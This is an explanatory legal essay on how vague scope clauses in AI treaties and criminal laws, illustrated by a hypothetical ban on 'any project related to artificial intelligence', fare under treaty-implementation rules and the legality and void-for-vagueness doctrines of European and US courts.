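# Vague scope in AI treaties and laws that punish individuals

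## What does it mean for an AI treaty to leave its scope vague?

A treaty or law about artificial intelligence (AI) needs a scope clause, which sets out the things, activities and persons it covers. The clause is vague when its wording does not settle some borderline cases. International agreements contain a good deal of vague language, often because the negotiating governments wanted it, and much of it does little harm. Criminal laws need to be more precise. Some of the proposals of 2025 and 2026 to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, carry prison terms, so it matters in practice whether a state could enforce an AI ban that exposes individuals to punishment but names no particular systems.

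A hypothetical treaty forbids "any project related to artificial intelligence" and provides for prison for individuals who take part. The wording is invented so that it can be compared with real texts. A researcher at a university hospital has built a tool that sorts incoming X-ray reports so that doctors see the urgent ones early. To build it, she downloaded an existing language model and adjusted it on a few thousand old reports. After reading the treaty, she asks the hospital's lawyer whether her work is now a crime.

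A treaty binds states, so the researcher cannot normally break it herself. She can break the implementing law, the national statute by which her state carries the treaty out. But if parliament copied the test clause into that statute word for word, the lawyer still cannot tell exactly which things, activities and people it covers. The statute does not define "artificial intelligence", which might mean the downloaded model, the finished tool, or equally the old spreadsheet formula that predicts how many beds the ward will need. A "project" that is "related to" AI could include building a model, buying a licence for one, or writing an article about it. The researcher clearly takes part in her own project, but perhaps so do the radiologist who labelled the old reports and the administrator who signed for the computer.

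### Models, training and FLOP

The AI model that the researcher downloaded is a large file of numbers. A program does arithmetic with those numbers to turn an input, such as an X-ray report, into an output, such as the word "urgent". A computer finds the numbers by training, which means feeding examples through the model, measuring how far each output is from the wanted one, shifting the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeating. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months in a data centre full of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training for an existing model. The researcher fine-tuned hers in an afternoon on one machine. Both count as training in the technical sense, so a ban on "training AI models" with no lower limit would cover her as well as the largest companies.

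Lawmakers who want a lower limit usually count arithmetic. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The number of FLOP that went into training is a rough guide to how capable a model is. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies. The amounts are so large that statutes give them in powers of ten: 10^25 is a one with 25 zeros after it. (Chip makers also write FLOPS, for operations per second, which is a speed and not a total.)

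These thresholds mainly serve to pick out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A general-purpose model can translate, write software and answer medical questions, whereas the hospital's tool can only sort reports. An AI system is whatever software or machine a given law treats as artificial intelligence. It is often a model with an interface and other software around it, but the definition differs from law to law.

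### Four drafting faults

People complain that a law is "vague" when they mean several different things, and the remedies differ.

A term is vague in the strict sense when it has borderline cases. A ban on "highly capable" AI models clearly covers the strongest model on the market and clearly excludes a spam filter, but two careful readers could disagree about many models in between without either being mistaken. Testing the models more thoroughly would not end the disagreement, because the phrase doesn't specify how capable a model must be to count.

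An ambiguous clause has two or more separate meanings, and the reader cannot tell which one the drafter intended. "No person shall provide AI training" could forbid running the computation that produces a model, or it could forbid a course that teaches office staff how to use one. Each meaning may be fairly precise on its own, so a drafter can remove the ambiguity by choosing one, sometimes by adding a single word. Vagueness is usually harder to remove.

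A clause is over-inclusive when it covers things that its purpose does not call for. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, examined one hundred definitions of AI from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would treat a sundial as AI. A sundial is a man-made object that takes an input, sunlight, and gives an output, the hour, on which people act, so a definition that mentions only devices, inputs and outputs does not exclude it. Another third of the jurisdictions did not define AI at all, so the test clause would not be unusual in leaving it undefined. The sample includes national strategies, where a loose definition does little harm, so the figures may make binding law look worse than it is.

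An under-inclusive clause leaves out cases that it should cover, given its purpose. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. Some definitions describe AI as a system that achieves its goals. They would exclude this car because it fails to achieve its goals, even though it is just the sort of car that a regulator would worry about.

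Whether a clause covers too much or too little depends on its purpose, and the test clause does not state one. The clause covers far too much if it is meant to prevent machines that nobody can control, but the hospital's sorting tool is a proper target if the clause is meant to keep all clinical and official judgement in human hands. A court that wanted to interpret the clause according to its purpose would first have to guess what that purpose was.

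One definition can have several of these faults at once. Schuett judged the existing definitions of AI to be highly over-inclusive and vague, and some of them under-inclusive too. Many compare machines with human intelligence, whose own definition is disputed. Others replace "intelligence" with "goal", which is no easier to define. Those that describe AI as a rational agent have to allow for limited rationality, and somebody must then decide how limited. Schuett also argued that the problem is inherent in the term "AI", so better drafting would not remove it. If that is right, it is a serious objection to the test clause, which relies on that term alone.

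Drafters sometimes knowingly accept vague wording because precise wording becomes outdated. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a research institute, described a trade-off between definitions based on humans and definitions based on technical capabilities. A US Department of Defense strategy used a human-based definition, "tasks that normally require human intelligence". Such wording adapts as the technology advances. Similar definitions have helped AI researchers by attracting funding for a broad set of problems and holding the research community together as its methods changed. But researchers need far less legal precision than a criminal court does.

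### Breadth and clarity

Breadth and vagueness are different problems, though they are easy to confuse in the test clause because it has both. A ban on "all computer programs" would be absurdly broad, covering even a hospital's payroll software, but it would be clear. The researcher's lawyer could quickly tell her that her work would be a crime. A ban on "AI models that are dangerously good at designing toxins" would cover perhaps a handful of models in the world, but it would give less guidance, because people who build models for drug discovery could not tell from the text at what point "good" becomes "dangerously good".

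The phrase "any project related to" AI makes the test clause broader but not clearer, although someone might argue that it leaves hardly any doubt because it forbids whatever touches AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task* points out that the autofill in a Google search box and the large language model GPT-4 are both technically AI systems. On a literal reading, then, anyone who adds search suggestions to a shop's website takes part in a forbidden project, and it is unclear whether the electrician who wires the shop does too. Officials would presumably not prosecute either of them, but then the limits of the ban would depend on the officials' judgment, and nobody could find those limits in the statute.

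Critics made a similar objection to the European Union's draft AI law of 2021. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), from a German technical institute whose staff also advise companies on AI, objected that the draft defined almost all existing and future software as "AI". But the draft covered only software developed with techniques on an annexed list, so the strength of the objection depends on how broad that list was. The test clause has no list to narrow it.

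### When the duty falls on a state

How much an unclear word matters depends on who bears the consequences. The best existing comparison is the framework convention on AI and human rights, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty in this field.

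The convention's scope is wide. Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, "that may influence physical or virtual environments". The drafters took the text from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), they contrasted such systems with simpler software that follows rules written wholly by people. They wanted legal certainty and wording abstract enough to survive changes in technology.

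The convention covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, and its drafters deliberately gave no closed list of them. The explanatory report gives eight examples, from planning and design through model building and fine-tuning to the retirement of the system. The convention applies to these activities where they have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to the protection of their national security.

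The convention also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with those same values. It would therefore not cover the hospital researcher while she built her tool, but it probably would once doctors relied on it. A trial on real patients' reports would be borderline.

The convention is even looser about whom it covers. Each Party, meaning each state or organisation that the treaty binds, must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A Party may either apply the convention's principles to other private actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. In their declarations, Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union said it will work through its own AI Act.

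The convention places its duties on "each Party", and no article creates an offence or sets a penalty for an individual. The Swiss law firm Bär & Karrer, in *No Swiss AI Act*, notes that the convention is not self-executing, so it does not bind private parties directly and Switzerland must first amend its own law. Another Swiss firm, Homburger, adds in *Swiss AI Regulation* that the convention prescribes no specific prohibitions. Article 16 comes closest, requiring each Party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

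If two Parties disagree about what an AI system is, Article 29 directs them to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice, such as the Conference of the Parties. This standing meeting of their representatives can also recommend an interpretation. Each Party may write a more precise definition into its own law, provided that it does not narrow the convention's scope. The treaty's wording can be open partly because national legislators can make it more precise before it applies to anyone's work.

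The convention is not in force, so it is not yet known how well this works in practice. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026.

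The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union's ratification counted toward the five but not the three, so the convention still needed four more, including at least three from member states. It enters into force at least three months after the requirement is met, so a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027. The Swiss government committed itself to ratification in February 2025 but plans to consult the public on its implementing act only in spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from OFCOM, the Swiss communications office.

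### When the duty falls on a person

The same open wording has very different effects in a criminal offence. When two governments disagree about the meaning of "AI system", their officials exchange letters and nobody loses their liberty. Under the test clause, a police officer must decide whether to seize the researcher's computer, and a prosecutor must decide whether to charge her. A judge must then decide whether the offence covers what she did, even though nobody had interpreted its wording when she acted. Even if she is acquitted, she may have faced months of legal costs and a suspended career. Many legal systems limit the use of vague offences through the legality principle, which allows a state to punish people only under a law that was clear and in force when they acted.

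Schuett observed that if policymakers settled on a single definition of AI, they would merely pass its problems on to the judiciary. That can be tolerable in ordinary regulation, where courts work out what the law covers through a series of disputes about permits and fines, and companies adjust to the judgments. But if the law carries a prison term, the hospital researcher could be the defendant in the case that first establishes what "related to" means.

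## How can a treaty lead to the punishment of a person?

Some legal step must connect a treaty between states to a charge against the hospital researcher. An international court may try people for crimes that a treaty defines. A treaty may instead require every state to create a particular offence and then either prosecute suspects or extradite them (hand them over to another state for trial). The loosest kind of treaty requires states only to prevent certain conduct, and each state chooses its own penalties. Cleveland and Dodge (2015), in *Defining and Punishing Offenses Under Treaties*, sorted treaties into four categories similar to these but thought a spectrum was more accurate.

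### Trial by an international court

States adopted the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* in 1998, and it came into force in 2002. It set up a permanent court in The Hague that can try individuals. The court complements national courts. Article 5 limits the court to four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression.

The Statute defines these crimes at length. Genocide means any of five listed acts, such as killing members of a group, when the person intends to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The article on war crimes lists 59 acts. Some of the acts the Statute lists are open-ended. Crimes against humanity, for example, include "other inhumane acts of a similar character", but the prosecutor must prove that the accused intentionally caused great suffering or serious injury as part of a widespread or systematic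 attack on civilians.

The history of the crime of aggression is the closest parallel to the test clause. In 1998, the drafters of the Statute listed aggression as a crime without defining it, and they barred the court from trying anyone for it until states agreed on a definition, which they did in June 2010. The drafters were similarly cautious about "inherently indiscriminate" weapons. Using one is a war crime under that provision only if a comprehensive ban covers the weapon and an annex to the Statute names it.

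No article of the Rome Statute covers building AI. States could amend it, as they did in 2017 when they added the use of biological weapons to its list of war crimes, or they could found a new court. Either way, they would have to agree on a definition of the crime, and one broad enough to cover building an AI that sorts X-ray reports would not suit a court for the gravest international crimes.

### A duty to prosecute or extradite

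Most treaties about crime leave trials to national courts. The *1997 International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings*, in force since 23 May 2001 according to the United Nations, is typical. Under Article 2, a person commits an offence by unlawfully and intentionally placing or detonating a lethal device in a public place, a government building, a transport system or an infrastructure facility. The person must also intend to kill, seriously injure, or cause extensive destruction that is likely to bring major economic loss.

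Suppose a man bombs a railway station in one member state and flees to another. Article 4 requires both states to make the offence defined in Article 2 a crime under their own law, with penalties that fit its gravity. The state where he is hiding must investigate and, if the circumstances warrant it, make sure he does not leave. It must then extradite him or, under Article 8, submit the case to its own prosecutors, even though the bomb went off abroad. The prosecutors decide whether to prosecute as they would for any other grave offence under national law, so Article 8 does not guarantee a trial.

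The convention defines a device by what it is designed to do or can do, without naming any particular explosive, and the required act and intent narrow the offence further. Someone who contributes to a group's bombing other than as an accomplice or organiser commits an offence only if they do so intentionally and either aim to further the group's criminal purpose or know what the group intends. The test clause punishes anyone who "takes part" in a project, without any such condition, so the electrician and the radiologist have reason to worry.

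### A duty to prevent

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, commits states in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), summarises Article IV as requiring each state to take any national measures necessary to prohibit and prevent these activities. One state might respond with long prison terms, while another might rely more on laboratory licences and inspections. The later Chemical Weapons Convention expressly requires states to pass penal legislation.

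The boundary between this kind of treaty and the prosecute-or-extradite kind is not sharp. Cleveland and Dodge placed conventions on biological weapons among those that require states to punish individuals, presumably because a state could hardly prevent private weapons work without criminal law. Several treaties can also cover the same subject. The Biological Weapons Convention deals with making and keeping the weapons, while the Rome Statute allows an international court to try a person who uses them in war.

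A treaty of this kind can, like the Council of Europe's AI convention, leave the precise rules to national legislators. Cleveland and Dodge cite the treaty on diplomatic relations, which obliges states to prevent any disturbance of an embassy's peace or "impairment of its dignity". Nobody could sensibly prosecute a person for impairing dignity. To carry out the duty, the United States used a statute that restricted protests near embassies. A federal appeals court upheld the statute as a more precise version of a broad principle. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court was not convinced that the statute was tailored closely enough to the treaty obligation, and pointed out that an interest recognised in international law does not automatically outweigh free speech. Putting the treaty's duty into more precise words therefore did not protect the statute from the US Constitution.

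The test clause combines features of the two kinds of treaty that rely on national courts. It calls for prison, as a treaty against terrorist bombing does in substance, but it describes the forbidden conduct about as loosely as a treaty describes the duty to protect an embassy's dignity.

### Why a court needs an implementing law

A judge could not sentence anyone under the bombing convention alone. Article 4 calls for "appropriate penalties" without specifying a number of years, and each country must decide which court hears the case and how. A duty to prevent is usually even less use to a judge, since it may not describe an individual offence. States therefore pass implementing laws, which extradition can also require. The UK Government's *Extradition (Terrorist Bombings) Order 2002* (2002) listed the foreign states that had joined the convention and adjusted Britain's existing extradition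 arrangements with them to include the convention's offences.

Some treaties, which American lawyers call self-executing, take effect in national courts without further legislation. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), a Mexican national sentenced to death in Texas relied on a judgment of the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between countries. That court had found that the United States failed to inform him and fifty others of their right to contact their consulate. Nobody disputed that the judgment bound the United States under international law. But the Supreme Court held that it did not bind Texas courts, because none of the treaties requiring compliance was self-executing for this purpose and Congress had passed no statute to give the judgment effect.

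Sloss (2012) argued that American courts and scholars have misunderstood self-execution by treating it as a matter of treaty interpretation. He distinguished what a treaty obliges the United States to do, which is a matter of international law, from which part of government must carry it out. Under this distinction, the test clause might well oblige the United States to imprison people who take part in AI projects, but that would not mean a prosecutor could charge anyone before Congress had acted.

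The American position is fairly settled for criminal law. It is clearest in *The Over the Top* (1925), a Prohibition-era case from the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut. In October 1924, the crew of a British schooner sold 25 cases of whisky to an undercover federal agent about 19 miles off the American coast. The government asked the court to confiscate the ship and its cargo. It relied partly on tariff law, which reached only 12 miles out to sea, and partly on a new treaty in which Britain had agreed that American officers could seize suspected smuggling ships within one hour's travel of the shore.

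The judge dismissed the claims. The treaty allowed a seizure, but it did not make a sale at that distance an offence. Even if it had prohibited the sale, he wrote, prosecutors could not have brought an indictment until Congress had defined the crime and set the penalty, because "for this purpose no treaty is self-executing." He listed earlier treaties for which Congress had passed penal laws, on subjects including the slave trade, undersea cables and seal hunting.

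One trial judge decided this in a confiscation case, and he openly disagreed with a New York court that had read the same treaty the other way. He also left open whether the President and Senate could ever create a crime by treaty alone. But the U.S. Supreme Court took a compatible view in another liquor case. It treated an allegation that the accused had conspired to violate a treaty as surplus wording because the treaty prescribed no offence. Cleveland and Dodge reported that it is generally accepted that a prosecution ordinarily needs a statute. They added that the United States therefore does not generally negotiate treaties that impose criminal liability directly on individuals.

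Some academics disagree. Van Der Vyver argued in *Prosecuting Offenses Against the Law of Nations in the United States* that American courts could try an international offence that Congress had not defined, provided that international law defined it clearly enough and the legislature had given a court jurisdiction over it. The test clause would not meet the first condition, so a prosecutor could not rely on it directly even under this theory.

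Other countries give treaties more direct effect than the United States does. That would not help a prosecutor much here, because a clause that calls for prison without setting a minimum or maximum term still leaves the judge to invent the sentence.

### Three states implement the test clause

Suppose three states ratify the test clause and each passes an implementing law. State A makes it a crime to develop any software by machine learning, meaning any method in which a computer finds a model's numbers through training. State B punishes only people who train frontier models, which it identifies by a compute threshold. State C copies the test clause word for word.

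| Conduct | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Fine-tuning the X-ray sorting tool | Crime | No crime | Probably a crime |
| Writing a diagnosis program with hand-typed rules | No crime | No crime | Unclear |
| Writing a magazine article about AI | No crime | No crime | Unclear |

The researcher built her tool in State A and has since taken a job in State B. State A asks for her extradition. State B's court refuses because she trained nothing near the threshold, so her case fails the test of dual criminality, the usual condition that the conduct be a crime in both states. A duty to prosecute or extradite would not change the result. State B would have to submit the case to its prosecutors, who would find no offence in their own law and close the case.

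If she had moved to State C instead, the judge at the extradition hearing would have to decide whether fine-tuning a small model for a hospital is a project "related to" AI. State C's vague law would then affect a request from State A, even though State A's own law is reasonably clear. If State C instead asked State A to extradite a programmer for typing diagnostic rules by hand, State A would refuse, no matter how State C's courts read the clause.

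All three states would probably cooperate against a person who had trained a frontier model. Any two of them can extradite to each other only for conduct that both punish, so State B's narrow law limits extradition to or from State B. The bombing convention avoids much of this problem because every member must enact the same Article 2 offence. Article 9 also makes that offence extraditable between members, although the requested state's other legal conditions still apply. States that ratified the test clause would share only a phrase, so their offences could still differ.

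Courts do not always apply dual criminality rigidly. In *Factor v. Laubenheimer* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a man's argument that the United States could not extradite him to Britain unless the American state where he was found also treated his conduct as a crime. The court held that judges should interpret a duty to extradite more liberally than a criminal statute. But the treaty in that case named the offence, and the law at the place of refuge generally recognised it as criminal. Fine-tuning a hospital tool is not a crime in State B under any description, so a liberal approach would not help State A much.

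### Can all three states claim to comply?

Each government can defend its law. State A can cite the word "any" and say that it has covered the main technology behind modern AI. State B can say that the negotiators were worried about the most capable systems and that nobody meant to ban hospital software. State C can show that its statute's wording matches the treaty's.

Other members might accuse State B of doing too little. It could not reply that its constitution forbids a broader offence. Under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, which sets general rules for treaties, a state may not use its internal law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. If State B's constitution did forbid vague offences, its courts might refuse to apply a statute that copied the clause, but a narrower statute might breach the treaty. Its safest course would be to argue that the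 treaty itself has the narrower meaning.

Articles 31 to 33 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) govern that argument. Article 31 requires a reader to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and any annexes (Villiger, 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). The reader also takes into account later agreements between the parties and their shared practice in applying the treaty. The ordinary meaning of "any project" favours State A or State C. The test clause has no preamble, annex or stated purpose, so Article 31 gives State B little support unless most other members also pass narrow laws.

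Article 32 is more promising for State B because it lets interpreters use the negotiating records, among other aids, to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. A ban on search suggestions could plausibly count as absurd. State B would have a reasonable case if the records showed that delegates had discussed only the largest models, but if they showed that delegates had disagreed and chosen broad words to finish the conference, they would not settle the meaning.

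Under Article 33, when a treaty has authentic texts in several languages, each text normally has equal authority. If a difference in meaning remains after ordinary interpretation, the reader adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose. If the test clause had an equally authentic French version, the word "projet" could cause such a difference. It can mean a plan that nobody has started to carry out, so the French text might extend the ban to a researcher's notes for a future tool. Diplomats could reconcile the texts over several meetings, but a researcher who reads only the English text could hardly be expected to do so before starting work.

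### Interpretation against a defendant

Suppose that arbitrators eventually rule, in good faith and for sound reasons, that the treaty covers all fine-tuning. State B would be obliged to the other parties to broaden its law. The ruling would not make the researcher guilty in State B, because she would have to be charged under State B's statute, which covers only frontier models. In State C, whose statute uses the treaty's wording, a prosecutor might cite the ruling as guidance, but a criminal court would still have to decide whether the statute itself made her conduct a crime when she acted.

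International criminal law takes the same approach when a treaty defines the crime directly rather than through a national statute. Article 22 of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy. If the definition is ambiguous, they must interpret it in favour of the person under investigation or on trial. Judges therefore cannot convict someone on a reading that is merely reasonable in light of the treaty's purpose.

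The judge in the whisky case followed similar reasoning. Although he had no doubt that the treaty aimed to stop ships like this one, he refused to measure the one-hour limit by the top speed of the agents' empty boat in daylight, because fines and forfeitures depended on the answer. The government had to prove how far the boat could travel in an hour at night with the whisky on board, but it had no evidence of that.

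A treaty's purpose can sometimes help a defendant by giving a court grounds to read a broad statute narrowly. The US Supreme Court read the American chemical weapons statute this way in *Bond v. United States* (2014), though chiefly to respect the powers of the individual states. The prosecution has no equivalent way to broaden State B's offence. Parliament would have to amend the statute, and the new offence could apply only to fine-tuning done after the amendment took effect.

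## How precise must a law be before someone can be punished under it?

Under almost every legal system, State B could not apply a new offence to the researcher's earlier work. It is harder to say whether a court can imprison someone under a law that was in force at the time but did not clearly cover what they did. European and American courts both require some precision but test for it differently.

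### The treaty texts

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, contains the most widely accepted version of the legality principle. Under Article 15, a court may not convict a person for an act that was not a criminal offence under national or international law when the person committed it, or impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied at that time. If the law later sets a lighter penalty, the offender benefits from the change.

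Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) contains the first two rules in almost the same words. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against member states of the Council of Europe, ruled in 2009 that Article 7 also implies the third. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains all three and adds that a penalty must not be disproportionate to the offence. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, so it would apply to an AI ban that the EU adopted but probably not to one that a member state passed on its own.

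The Covenant and the European Convention forbid governments to suspend the principle even in a public emergency, so a state could not suspend it by declaring AI an emergency. All three texts allow punishment for acts that were already criminal under general principles of law recognised by the international community. The drafters had the trials of Nazi leaders in mind when they wrote the earlier texts, and ordinary AI research falls far outside this exception.

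None of these articles expressly requires a criminal law to be clear; judges inferred that requirement. If a statute is so vague that a court decides what it covers only at trial, the defendant is hardly better off than under a law passed after the act.

Article 22 of the Rome Statute goes further than the human rights texts because it requires judges to interpret unclear wording strictly, in favour of the accused. It binds only the judges of the International Criminal Court, though many national courts follow a similar rule, which American lawyers call lenity. Strict construction works best on an ambiguous clause, where the judge can choose the narrower of two meanings. It is less useful for a vague clause, because an acquittal in one borderline case shows later defendants only that one more set of facts falls outside the offence.

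### Foreseeability in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a person could have foreseen, when they acted, that the law made their conduct a crime. It set out this reading of Article 7 in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993).

Minos Kokkinakis was a Jehovah's Witness whom the Greek police had arrested more than sixty times. In March 1986 he and his wife called at a woman's home in Crete and talked to her about religion. Her husband, the cantor of the local Orthodox church, told the police. The Greek courts convicted Kokkinakis of proselytism. A 1930s statute defined this as, "in particular", any direct or indirect attempt to intrude on the beliefs of a person of another faith in order to undermine them. The means could include inducements, fraud, or taking advantage of the person's inexperience, trust or naivety.

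In Kokkinakis v. Greece, the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights not only forbids retroactive punishment but also requires the law to define offences clearly. People must be able to know from the law's wording, and if necessary from the courts' interpretation, which acts will make them liable. The court accepted that many statutes are somewhat vague because rigid wording cannot keep pace with changing circumstances. Greek law passed the test because there was a settled, published body of rulings on proselytism. Kokkinakis still won on freedom of religion because the Greek courts had repeated the words of the statute without explaining what improper means he had used.

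*Cantoni v. France* (1996) is closer to a dispute about what counts as AI. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold vitamin C, hydrogen peroxide, surgical alcohol and similar goods. A French court convicted him of unlawfully selling medicinal products, which only pharmacists could sell. The statute defined a medicinal product partly by whether the seller presented it as able to cure or prevent disease. French trial and appeal courts had disagreed about whether such goods were medicinal, and some did not treat vitamin C as a medicine. Cantoni argued that he could not have known from the definition what was forbidden, because judges disagreed about it.

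The Strasbourg court rejected Cantoni's complaint. It reasoned that laws have to be general, so legislators often use categories instead of exhaustive lists, and categories have grey areas at their edges. Doubt about borderline facts does not breach Article 7 if the provision is "sufficiently clear in the large majority of cases". How much clarity a law needs depends on its content, the field it covers, and the number and status of the people it addresses. A law can be foreseeable even if a person has to take legal advice to understand it. The court expected this particularly of professionals, who are used to being cautious in their work. France's highest criminal court had ruled consistently on these products, so a competent lawyer could have warned Cantoni that he was running a real risk of prosecution.

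The judgment helps anyone drafting an AI offence, since AI developers are professionals and the large ones employ many lawyers. But the researcher's lawyer would have no rulings on the test clause to consult, whereas Cantoni's lawyer would have had years of rulings.

Estonian courts convicted Jaak Liivik, who had run the state's privatisation agency, of misusing his office in the sale of the national railway. The offence required significant damage, which the courts found partly in a risk to state assets that had not led to any loss and partly in "moral damage" to the state's interests. In *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that such broad notions and vague criteria made the offence unforeseeable, even for a senior official.

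*Del Río Prada v. Spain* (2013) concerned the length of a prison sentence. Spanish courts had sentenced Inés del Río Prada to more than 3,000 years for attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA in the 1980s, but the law capped her time in prison at thirty years. She earned nearly nine years of remission by working in prison, and the prison proposed to release her in July 2008. However, Spain's Supreme Court had ruled in another prisoner's case in 2006 that courts should deduct remission from each sentence in turn, not from the thirty-year cap. Because her sentences totalled more than 3,000 years, she would still have to serve the full thirty, and her release date moved to June 2017.

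The Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg court's largest panel, found a breach of Article 7. When the Spanish courts sentenced her, the settled practice was to deduct remission from the cap, and nothing suggested that this would change. Judges may develop the law gradually, but they may not lengthen a person's punishment through a reversal that nobody could have foreseen. The same limit would apply to a court that slowly widened the meaning of "artificial intelligence" as the technology spread.

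### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement in America

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a United States court may refuse to enforce a criminal law if the law does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. The doctrine is based on the constitutional ban on taking a person's liberty without due process of law.

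The Supreme Court stated the rule about notice in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). Oklahoma required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality". Violators faced a fine or three to six months in jail, and each day was a separate offence. A company building bridges for the state challenged the law. The Court pointed out that employers paid a range of wages for the same kind of work, so there was no single current rate, and that the statute did not define how far a "locality" extended. People of common intelligence would have to guess at the law's meaning and would differ about how to apply it. More information about wages would not have solved the problem, because the statute did not specify which wages to use.

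In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the US Supreme Court identified three problems with vague laws. They trap innocent people, they leave police officers, judges and juries to decide basic policy case by case, and, when they touch on free speech, they lead people to avoid lawful speech in order to be safe. Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration of about two hundred people outside an Illinois high school, and the city prosecuted him partly under an ordinance against wilfully making a noise that disturbed, or tended to disturb, a school session. The Court upheld the ordinance, remarking that nobody can expect "mathematical certainty" from language. Although "disturb" is imprecise, the ordinance applied only beside a school during classes, and Illinois courts had read similar laws to require actual or imminent disruption.

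In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who loitered or wandered on the streets to give a police officer "credible and reliable" identification on request. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson about fifteen times in under two years. He was prosecuted twice and convicted once. The Court found that the law set no standard for what a person had to produce, so the officer could decide whether someone had complied. It called the need for minimal guidelines for enforcement the more important part of the vagueness doctrine. A government's promise to prosecute only serious cases would therefore do little to protect a broad AI offence from being struck down.

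Most of these laws were local or minor, but *Johnson v. United States* (2015) dealt with a federal law that set a minimum sentence of fifteen years in prison for illegally possessing a gun if the person had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. "Violent felony" included any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. Under the Supreme Court's precedents, judges had to imagine the ordinary case of that crime and estimate how risky it was. They could not consider whether Johnson himself had endangered anyone.

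The Court held the clause void because judges had no reliable way to identify the ordinary case and the statute did not specify how much risk was enough. It treated its failure to find a workable test in four earlier cases as further evidence of vagueness. It also rejected the argument that a law is valid as long as some conduct clearly falls within it.

*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) applied the same reasoning to deportation. James Dimaya, a lawful resident from the Philippines, had two convictions for burglary. The government sought to deport him under a clause covering any crime that "by its nature" involved a substantial risk of force. Five justices found the clause too vague, even though deportation is a civil matter. Four of them applied the strict criminal standard because deportation is so severe. Justice Gorsuch, the fifth, thought civil laws should generally have to meet the same standard.

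In *Johnson*, the Court objected to applying words such as "substantial risk" to an imagined crime, not to having a jury apply them to what the defendant actually did. A law against training a model in a way that created a substantial risk of mass casualties would therefore not be void on this ground alone, though a jury might find the risk hard to judge.

Some people could still be punished under a vague AI ban. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court held that people whose own conduct a statute clearly covers cannot complain that it is vague as applied to somebody else. The statute prohibited material support for terrorist organisations, including "training" in the sense of teaching. Under this rule, a company that had trained a frontier model would have a weaker vagueness defence than the researcher. However, the rule is hard to reconcile with *Johnson*, and lower courts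 have not fully done so.

### Business rules and the mental element

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained why some laws may be less precise than others. An Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, a shop that sold pipes, rolling papers and roach clips, challenged the ordinance before the village had enforced it. Because the shop challenged the whole ordinance, the Court required it to show that the ordinance was vague in all its applications. The shop could not, because it displayed some of its goods beside magazines about drugs, and the ordinance clearly covered those goods.

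The Court tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation because such rules often cover a narrow subject, and because businesses plan ahead, can be expected to read the relevant law, and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. Civil penalties also do less damage than criminal ones when the wording is imprecise. An AI law that fined companies for failing to file a report would face an easier test than one that imprisoned their engineers. A law that threatened constitutional rights, such as free speech, would face a stricter test.

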